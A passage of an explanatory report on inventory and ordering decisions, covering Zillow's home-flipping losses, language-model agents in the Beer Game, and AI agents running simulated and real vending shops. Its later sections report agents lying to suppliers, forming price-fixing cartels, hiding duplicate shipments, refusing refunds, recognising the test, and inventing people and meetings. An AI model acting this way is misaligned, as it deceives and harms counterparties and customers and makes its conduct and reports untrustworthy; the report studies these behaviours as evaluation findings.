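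An appeals court upheld that order in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025). On 5 October 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal, according to the court's *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027.

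A trial could reveal internal evidence on how managers chose the overlays. But the jury would have to decide whether Zillow misled investors, and could do that without working out how much of the loss came from overlays and how much from forecasts.

### Opendoor and Offerpad

Zillow's two largest rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, also made quick cash offers for homes and stayed in the business after Zillow left. Such companies bought about 28,000 homes in the third quarter of 2021, up from 15,000 in the second, according to *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021). Zillow bought about a third of those 28,000 homes. The whole industry was growing quickly, so Zillow might have bought many more homes that summer even without overlays.

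Slower price growth also affected the whole industry. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median difference between these companies' purchase and sale prices for a home fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter. In several cities, the typical home sold at a loss. These figures include Zillow's own sales, so they don't show how well its rivals did. Fortune's *Wall Street profits on Zillow's woes by gobbling up starter homes* (2022) reported that all three companies, not just Zillow, sold homes to large investors.

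Zillow's rivals continued, so uncertain prices did not force every company to close. That doesn't show that their forecasts were better or that they were making money. They may have bought in different cities, paid less for similar homes or had investors who would tolerate larger losses. Zillow also had a property website and advertising division to protect, which earned $130 million before tax in the same quarter that its home-selling division lost $422 million. A better test would compare what Zillow and Opendoor earned on similar homes bought in the same city and month, with Zillow's overlays recorded separately.

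## Language-model agents ordering stock in the Beer Game

In the Beer Game, a classroom simulation that MIT developed in the 1960s, researchers can repeat ordering decisions under identical conditions. They can't repeat Zillow's purchases from the summer of 2021 to see what the company would have paid without its purchase target.

In the Beer Game, four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week, every player receives a delivery, ships what the firm below has ordered, and places one order with the firm above. The factory orders from its own production line. An order takes about a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a firm pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case of backlog, which is beer it owes but cannot yet ship. The team tries to minimise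 the total cost of all four firms, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard game, customers want 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 after that.

### Forgetting the beer already on order

Suppose a firm has 12 cases in stock and has been selling and ordering 4 a week. Its deliveries arrive four weeks after it orders them, and its supplier never runs out. In week 1, demand rises to 8 a week and stays there. The firm wants to keep 12 cases in stock, so each week it orders that week's demand plus any shortfall below 12, ignoring the beer already on order. A second firm faces the same demand but orders enough to bring its stock plus the beer on order to 44 cases, which is 12 plus four weeks of demand. Negative stock in the table is backlog.

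| Week | First firm's stock | First firm's order | Second firm's stock | Second firm's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | −4 | 24 | −4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 14 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 18 | −12 | 32 | 12 | 8 |

Both firms run short in week 4, because nothing they order after the rise can arrive before week 5. The first firm then repeatedly orders beer for the same gap, so its stock reaches 52 cases in week 10. It orders nothing for eight weeks, and by week 18 it has a backlog of 12 cases, three times its first shortage. At the game's prices, the 18 weeks cost the first firm $180 and the second $94.

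When the firm decides how much more beer to buy, it gives no value to the beer it has already bought that will arrive in the coming weeks. This mistake resembles setting a terminal value of zero.

The first firm's supplier sees orders climb from 4 cases to 24 and then stop for eight weeks, although customers changed their demand only once. If the supplier uses the same rule, its own orders will swing even more. The bullwhip effect is this growth in order swings from the shop up to the factory. Researchers often measure it by dividing the variance of a firm's orders over time by the variance of the orders it receives. A ratio above 1 means the firm has amplified the swings. Some amplification is reasonable because higher demand requires more beer in transit, which is why the second firm also ordered 24 cases once.

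### People and language models make the same mistake

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and business executives. *Management Science* published the study as Sterman (1989). The teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have achieved. The variance of orders rose from 13 at the retailer to 72 at the factory.

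To find out why, Sterman fitted each player's orders to the rule

$$O_t = \max\left\{0,\; \hat{D}_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta L_t)\right\}$$

Here $\hat{D}_t$ is the demand the player expects, $S_t$ is stock minus backlog, $L_t$ is the beer on order and $S'$ is the target. Each week the player tries to close a share α of the gap to the target, counting a share β of the beer on order. Both firms in the table have α = 1, but β is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. In the best version of the rule Sterman found, α and β were both 1.

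The players' average β was 0.34. One player, who ran a factory, had a β of 0 and an α of 0.65. This player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock later peaked at 69 cases, after the distributor had cut its orders to about 5 a week.

Most players blamed the customers, and when Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they usually drew a large rise followed by a fall. They thought they needed better forecasts, but a player who ignores the beer already on order would order too much even with a perfect forecast. Sterman doubted that real managers forget their own orders. He thought the more likely problem was that firms cannot see their competitors' orders.

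Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the bullwhip effect still occurred after they told all the players how customer demand would vary and removed the effect's usual operational causes.

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with language-model agents, using GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models. They ran each arrangement 32 times, for 20 game weeks per run, with customer demand varying randomly between 0 and 8 cases. In every arrangement, the agents gave too little weight to goods already on order, and orders varied more towards the factory.

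People's results are a poor guide to how much agents' results will vary. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions with language models, including Croson and Donohue's. The models usually reproduced the direction of the human results, but often not the spread. They did not test models trained to reason at length before answering.

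### Agents against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put an agent in each of the four roles. Each week, each agent received a prompt listing its stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery, and had to reply with one number. People chose the model, wrote the instructions and set any limits, but the agents placed every order.

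The researchers compared the agents with student teams at Georgia Tech. Eleven teams had an average cost of 3,207 in the 20-week game. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920. The table shows the agents' average costs in the same game, first without and then with the changes discussed below.

| Model | No changes | Budget cap | Customer demand shared | Reworded objective | Cap and shared demand |
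|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | 3,956 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 2,620 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,758 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 708 | 678 | 1,236 | 652 |

The lowest figure, 652, is the basis for the paper's headline claim that agents can cut costs by up to 80% compared with people. In the text, the model behind this result is Qwen-3 4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, but in the detailed results it is Qwen2.5 3B.

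A few very bad games raised the student average. Five of the 11 teams had costs below 1,100, and the median team's cost was 1,735. GPT-5 mini's unaided average was a third below the student average but higher than the median team's cost. Qwen's advantage is more secure because its cost of 652 is lower than the best student team's 695.5. Long and colleagues defend using students by citing earlier studies in which students and experienced managers got similar results.

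The length of the game also matters, because a short test can end before the beer from panic orders has arrived and filled the warehouses. The paper lists costs for six student teams at both 20 and 25 weeks. Their average rose from 2,903 to 6,239, so the last five weeks cost more than the first 20. (The paper prints the second average as 6,739, which does not match its list.) The researchers excluded a seventh team, whose cost rose from 6,258.5 to 79,878.5. GPT-5 mini's average cost was also 83% higher in the 25-week game than in the 20-week one.

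### Thirty runs of the same game

When Wodecki and colleagues ran their group of agents twice in the same simulated factory, one run made a large profit and the other a loss. Long and colleagues ran the 25-week Beer Game 30 times for each model, with the same demand and instructions every time.

| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst run |
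|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 2,103 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 26% | 2,847 |

A company using GPT-5 mini could expect a cost of about 3,900, but the cost might be more than twice that even with the same customer demand.

The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares orders across the weeks of one game. Long and colleagues also compared orders in the same week across repeated games. Write $q_{k,t}$ for the order that firm k places in week t, counting the retailer as firm 1 and the factory as firm 4. Their ratio is

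$$\Psi_k(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r\left(q_{k,t}\right)}{\mathrm{Var}_r\left(q_{k-1,t}\right)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_r$ is the variance across runs. Suppose the retailer orders 8, 8, 8, 9 and 7 cases in week 15 of five runs, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8, 12 and 8. The wholesaler's variance is 16 times the retailer's, so the ratio is 16. The researchers call it agent bullwhip when this variance grows up the chain or, at a single firm, from week to week.

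With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders were similar in every run, while the distributor's and factory's varied widely, especially late in the game. The pattern remained when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused it. An agent that orders slightly more in one run changes its own stock and its supplier's, so the agents face different situations for the rest of the game.

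Long and colleagues proved a lower limit on this growth in a simplified chain, where orders can be negative. Each firm forecasts demand, giving a weight λ to the newest order it has received. It aims for a total of stock and beer on order equal to θ times the forecast, plus a random error with variance σ². The variance of the factory's orders across runs is then at least

$$2\sigma^2\left(1 + \Gamma + \Gamma^2 + \Gamma^3\right), \qquad \Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

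With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If σ² is 1 at every firm, the variance is 2 at the retailer and at least 56 at the factory. These firms already count all the beer on order, so correcting the mistake Sterman found would not remove this kind of amplification. Either the random errors have to become smaller or the firms have to react less to each new order.

### A limit on spending

The simplest intervention was a guardrail. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked orders it could not pay for. In the 20-week game, this lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen.

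In the 25-week game, the cap had a larger effect on Qwen-3 4B. Its average cost fell by 22%, and the standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 12%. The cost of the worst run fell by 45%, from 2,847 to roughly 1,570.

The budget was twice the total customer demand for the game. A real company would have to estimate that total in advance. If its estimate was too low, the budget could prevent it from meeting a genuine rise in demand, and if the estimate was too high, the budget would rarely limit its orders.

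Even with the right total, a limit this loose stops only extreme ordering. The first firm in the earlier example ordered 184 cases over 18 weeks, when customers wanted 144. A limit of 288 would not have affected it, although its costs were nearly double the second firm's. A limit on total spending also leaves the timing to the agent, which could spend most of its budget in one burst of large orders and have too little left for later weeks. A limit on each order would prevent that, but someone would have to choose it for each firm.

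### What the agents know and what they are asked to do

Normally, only the retailer sees customer demand. When Long and colleagues showed the current week's demand to all four agents in the supply chain, average costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 38% for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Qwen. A wholesaler with this information can tell whether a large order reflects higher customer demand or a retailer ordering more than it needs.

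Giving the agents more information did not always help. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current demand figure alone. Information about stock and goods on order helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. When they showed every agent the stock and backlog of all four firms, the total cost fell from 567 to 412 for a chain of GPT-5 agents and from 642 to 586 for GPT-4.1. But they also told the agents with shared information to make decisions that were best for the whole chain, while they told the others to use only their local information. Some of the improvement may have come from this change in instructions.

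Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) also found that sharing information reduced the bullwhip effect in *AIM-Bench*, a set of inventory tests for language-model agents. They measure the effect as a ratio of standard deviations instead of variances, so a ratio of 4 in their results equals 16 on the usual scale. For Qwen-2.5-72B, sharing lowered one ratio from 13.78 to 4.45 and another from 23.07 to 10.73.

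GPT-4o's bullwhip ratio fell almost to zero, which the researchers attribute to the model copying its partners. The ratio is a proxy metric, and a low value does not necessarily mean good ordering. A retailer that ordered 4 cases every week would score zero, but once customers wanted 8 cases a week and its stock ran out, its backlog would grow by 4 cases every week. A company that optimised only this ratio could therefore be permanently short of stock.

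Long and colleagues also reworded the objective, asking the agents to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs. If the weights match the two charges in the game, this is the same objective on a different scale, and a conventional planner would make the same plan for either. But the new wording cut costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini.

The paper calls the effect of the new wording on more advanced models negligible, but in its own figures costs fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick and rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen. A company would have to test the wording again whenever it changed models.

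### Why taking a vote did not help

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A common remedy is to ask many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. The orders still varied widely between runs, and some were still extreme. Using the median answer gave similar results.

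All 30 games started with the same stock and had the same demand, so they would have been identical if the vote had always produced the same order in the same situation. The votes must therefore still have differed in some weeks. This can happen when a model gives two answers about equally often, such as 8 cases and 12, because even a vote of 100 answers will then sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. Once the orders in two games differ, the agents face different situations in the following weeks.

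A vote also cannot correct a mistake that most of the answers share, such as failing to account for beer already on order. Long and colleagues concluded that the model's way of choosing orders had to change.

### Charging an order with the costs that follow

The researchers did this with reinforcement learning, which changes a model so that it becomes more likely to repeat decisions that scored well. They trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated Beer Games and scored the order in week t as

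$$r_t = -\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} c_\tau$$

where $c_\tau$ is the cost in week τ and T is the last week. Each order is thus charged with the costs of its own week and every later week. The method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), plays a group of games and compares each score with the average for the same role and week. It makes orders with better scores more likely and orders with worse scores less likely.

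The two firms in the earlier example show why later costs matter. In week 4, both have a backlog of 4 cases and a cost of $4. The first firm orders 24 cases and the second orders 8. If the training counted only that week's cost, the two orders would score the same. With costs up to week 18 included, the order of 24 scores −174 and the order of 8 scores −88. The average is −131, so the training would discourage the order of 24 and encourage the order of 8.

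In week 1, the second firm ordered 24 cases and scored −94, while the first ordered 12 and scored −180, so the training would encourage the order of 24. An order of that size is good when little beer is on the way and bad when plenty is, and the later costs reflect the difference. Those costs also reflect every other order the firm places, so a single comparison is weak evidence and the model needs many games to learn from.

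Training lowered Qwen-3 4B's average cost over 30 runs of the 25-week game from 1,585 to 952. The standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 13%, and the cost of the worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. Even without a budget cap, every agent ordered fewer than 100 cases each week. The cap improved the results only slightly.

Demand in the training games varied randomly around an average that stayed constant throughout each game. The test used the standard jump from 4 cases to 8, so what the model had learned also worked for a demand pattern it had not trained on. But training and testing used the same supply chain with the same four roles, so the results do not show how the model would handle late trucks, a factory with limited capacity or customers who go elsewhere when the shop is empty.

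The score also stops at week T and excludes the value and cost of whatever is left. With a three-week delay, an order placed in the last two weeks arrives after scoring has ended, so its size doesn't affect the firm's own score. An excessive order placed a few weeks earlier incurs holding costs only briefly. Training on longer games or assigning a terminal value to the beer left in stock and on order would reduce this end effect. Sterman avoided a similar problem with human players by telling them the game would last 50 weeks and stopping it after about 36.

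### One shared model or four separate ones

In the successful training, one model played all four roles. Each copy received only its own firm's information during a game, but training updated the shared model using experience from all four roles. Long and colleagues then trained four separate models, one for each role, on that role's costs alone. These models did worse than the untrained one, and very large orders still appeared late in the game.

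An agent trained on its own firm's costs has little reason to order steadily. If a wholesaler orders 50 cases one week and none the next, much of the resulting cost falls on the distributor and the factory and isn't counted in the wholesaler's score. This is sub-optimisation, as with the shop's warehouse and sales department.

Long and colleagues attribute the shared model's success to learning from the whole chain's results. They tried scoring orders by the total cost of all four firms, but the model got its best results, including the average of 952, when they scored each role by its own later costs. These give a clearer signal because an unrelated mistake at the factory does not count against the retailer.

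The shared model may have succeeded because a habit it learned in one role, such as counting the beer on order, carried over to the others. Learning to order steadily as the factory would also have made it order more steadily as the distributor, the factory's customer. It also learned from four roles' orders instead of one role's, which could have helped even without coordination. Training four separate models on the whole chain's costs, each with as many examples as the shared model had, would help separate these explanations.

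Jiang and colleagues found a similar conflict without any training. In a chain of weaker agents with no shared information, replacing the wholesaler, distributor or factory with a stronger model lowered that firm's own cost but raised the total cost of the chain. Replacing all four agents lowered the total. A company that upgraded only its own ordering software and checked only its own costs would count the change as a success.

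### Ordering mistakes in simpler problems

Long and colleagues tested mostly small models. In the Beer Game, an agent chooses only one order quantity a week over a few months of simulated time, which is a much simpler task than running a small shop for months. The game also combines several difficulties, some of which Zhao and colleagues tested separately with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B.

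In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders once before it knows demand and throws away whatever it does not sell. If the profit on each sale is high, it should order more than average demand, because running out costs more than having some left over. People tend to order too close to the average. Zhao and colleagues measured this bias with the formula

$$q = \mu + (1-\alpha)(q^* - \mu)$$

where q is the order, μ is average demand and q* is the best order. In this formula, α is 0 for a shop that orders the best quantity and 1 for a shop that orders average demand. Suppose average demand is 100 and the best order is 150. GPT-4.1's α of 0.405 would mean an order of about 130, and GPT-4o's α of 1 an order of 100. DeepSeek-V3's α was 1.375, which would mean an order of about 81, on the wrong side of the average. A prompt that encouraged slower, more careful reasoning lowered Qwen's α from 0.70 to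 0.26.

Gemini showed no such bias, but it had the highest bullwhip ratios of the five models in the Beer Game, at 19.22 and 28.61. The newsvendor problem has no delivery delay and no stock to carry over, so a model can solve it without considering later weeks. A company that tested an agent only on problems like this would not learn how the agent handles goods on order.

Another test let stock carry over and made delivery times uncertain. On average, Qwen held 6.8 periods' worth of demand in stock and GPT-4.1 held 2.4, but they ran out about equally often, in 26% and 25% of periods. Qwen's costs were nearly twice as high, at 649 per period against 332. DeepSeek-V3 held only 1.7 periods' worth, ran out in 54% of periods and had costs of 794 per period.

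## Language-model agents running a small shop for months

In the Beer Game, an agent chooses one number a week. An agent running a shop must also find suppliers, agree prices and keep the shelves full, and a mistake in one month leaves less cash for the next. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built a simulated vending machine to measure how long agents can keep doing this. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version and its results.

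### The first simulated vending machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It uses a search engine to find wholesalers and emails them to ask what they sell. Another language model writes the replies, using real information about each company. Goods arrive at a storage room a few days after the agent orders them. The agent then tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather and the time of year.

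A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for 10 days in a row. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its own history, but it can save notes and look them up later.

The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes unsold goods at the price the agent paid for them. This terminal value is generous, because an agent that spends $100 on stock nobody wants loses no net worth. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. That run had the highest net worth, but the only run by either of the two leading models to finish with more than $500 in cash was a different one. The score rewarded unsold inventory, as the car makers' accounts did.

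Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person play for five hours through a chat window, with no more instruction than the models received.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67, the end of the run |
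| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than twice the person's score, but in at least one of its runs it sold nothing. The worst scores understate such failures because an agent that never bought or sold anything would lose only the daily fee. After 12 idle days, it would still have $476. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, but they played only once, which is too little to measure how much human results vary.

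### How the runs collapsed

Most collapses began when the agent treated goods on order as if they had already arrived. The supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and on that morning the agent would tell the worker to fill the machine. Sometimes the goods did not arrive until later in the day, so the worker reported an error. To recover, the agent only had to wait and check again. In the Beer Game, by contrast, agents gave too little weight to goods on order.

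The models then went wrong in different ways. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, although the simulation had no way to close it. When the $2 fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini typed its commands in the wrong format for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect.

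A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it identified that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

In other runs, the agents became less active. For long periods, o3-mini only moved the simulation on to the next day, paying the fee and selling nothing. All the models took far fewer actions per day after about day 120. Removing the fee did not increase GPT-4o mini's sales, apparently because the agent spent more of its time waiting.

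### Was a full memory to blame?

Language models often do worse with longer inputs, but Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing inputs could not fully explain the decline. If they did, sales should have stopped while the agent's visible history was still growing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history reached the 30,000-token limit. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the history reached its limit and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

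The correlation is weak support for this conclusion because it depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days but took 111 days to fill its memory. Its average and worst scores are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. But even a high correlation would not show that full memories caused the collapses, because an agent that takes few actions per simulated day will tend to fill its memory later and also stop selling later.

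Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped an average of 24 days before its memory was full, so running out of memory cannot have been the usual cause of its failures. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. This is evidence against a shortage of memory as the cause, but it is consistent with long inputs being harder to use. The test covered only one model, whose results varied widely from run to run.

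Newer models soon managed to keep selling. AIgazine reported that in the same simulation, Grok 4 kept selling for 99.5% of the simulated time and averaged $4,694. Its worst run, at $3,333, was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average.

### A full year with less reliable suppliers

Andon Labs then made the task longer and harder in *Vending-Bench 2*, where each run lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, substitute worse offers, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold goods no longer add to it.

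The change removes the reward for hoarding but creates one for letting stock run out just before the last day, although an owner who wanted to keep the shop open would need full shelves the next morning. Over a whole year the distortion is probably small, because it affects only the last few orders.

The table shows selected average balances. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November. Those for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the rest come from the company's leaderboard. The last column compares each balance with $63,000. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives this figure as Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in a year.

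| Model | Average balance after a year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |

Claude Opus 4.6 led its main rivals in early 2026, so the best score roughly doubled within the year. The $63,000 figure was calculated rather than achieved by a person playing the game, so it is a rough guide to how much scores could still improve.

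Andon Labs found two traits that the best models tend to share. They use their tools at a steady rate all year, and they get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. The gradual loss of activity seen in 2025 therefore no longer limits the strongest models, and much of the difference in scores now comes from how well models get good prices. If a machine sells 20 cans a day, paying $1.00 instead of $1.35 for each can adds $2,555 to the balance over a year. An agent that spends its first weeks looking for a cheaper supplier loses some early sales but saves money for the rest of the year.

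Most of the other decisions don't need such a long view. An order has to cover the delivery delay and the sales until the next delivery, which takes days or weeks. A high balance therefore shows that an agent can repeat a sound routine for a year and recover from setbacks. It is weaker evidence that the agent can plan a year ahead, since the task has no equivalent of a factory building up winter stock in summer.

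A final balance also gives little information about why an agent did well. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, makes this criticism and scores parts of the work separately. It lists other recent tests with larger businesses, including RetailBench, which simulates a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench, in which up to four online stores share a warehouse.

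The balance also leaves out the cost of running the agent. Andon Labs put this at $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. If the simulated profits were real, subtracting these costs would cut Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

Some models also recognise the test. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the original paper that each product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score, because the model also bargained poorly and had trouble remembering things. Still, a score can partly reflect a model's guesses about the test.

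### Lying to suppliers and fixing prices

Each agent was instructed to maximise its bank balance and told that it would be judged on nothing else. Many then did things that could raise the balance but that most owners would forbid.

In the September 2026 tests, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in view or its written reasoning showed that it had made the number up. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous supplier had charged.

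GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold products it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes not to mention duplicate shipments, and it refused most customers' refund requests.

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price in one game and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers.

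This conduct doesn't simply increase with ability. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than any of the three models in the September tests. A model can therefore score highly without dishonesty, though the $1.00 soda shows that dishonesty can be profitable in a particular negotiation. To measure how much dishonesty adds to the score, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without a rule against it.

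The bank balance is a proxy metric for what an owner wants, and it leaves out legal risk and the shop's reputation. Extending the simulation to two years would not fix this unless the simulated suppliers and customers remembered how the agent had treated them and changed their behaviour. An owner could instead ban price agreements and have a person review any refund the agent refuses. Models that suspect they are in a simulation may also be more willing to deceive a simulated supplier than a real one, so the tests may not predict how they would behave in a real shop.

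### Claude in charge of an office shop

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an agent with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about the first month. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop consisting of a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks in the company's San Francisco office. Staff paid at a tablet and sent requests over Slack. Under its instructions, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

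The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful items, but it set prices badly. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. It bought many cubes and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, and kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero that staff could get free from the refrigerator next to the shop.

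Staff also talked Claudius into giving out many discount codes and letting people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers, so this nearly amounted to cutting every price by a quarter. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

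Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, a longer planning horizon would not have prevented the losses. Selling a cube below cost loses money on the day of the sale, and Claudius already had instructions to make a profit.

The agent also began to act as if it were human. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff told it that the confusion was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not determine what triggered the episode.

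### New procedures and tools

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the shop's later months, when Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran it. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

In Anthropic's view, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

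The new tools gave Claudius information it had lacked. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by mistake. A customer database tracked orders, and a web browser let Claudius compare suppliers. Claudius could also use payment links to collect money before ordering a special item, such as a metal cube, so the shop would not be left with unsold stock if the customer changed their mind.

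The shop clearly improved, but Anthropic changed many things during the same months, including the model and its instructions, and did not run an unchanged shop for comparison. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

### A supervising agent with targets

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. It set goals such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it. In one message, Seymour Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and forbade profit margins below 50%, but miscalculated how much revenue the shop still needed by about $64.

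After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Suppose an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10. A 20% discount still leaves a profit of $2, but a full refund leaves a loss of $6 if the customer keeps the item. Anyone counting only discounts would therefore have seen a large improvement, even though some of the generosity had shifted to refunds, which can cost the shop more.

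Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their instructions. Anthropic concluded that Seymour Cash was not much help as a supervisor and that the business may have made money despite it.

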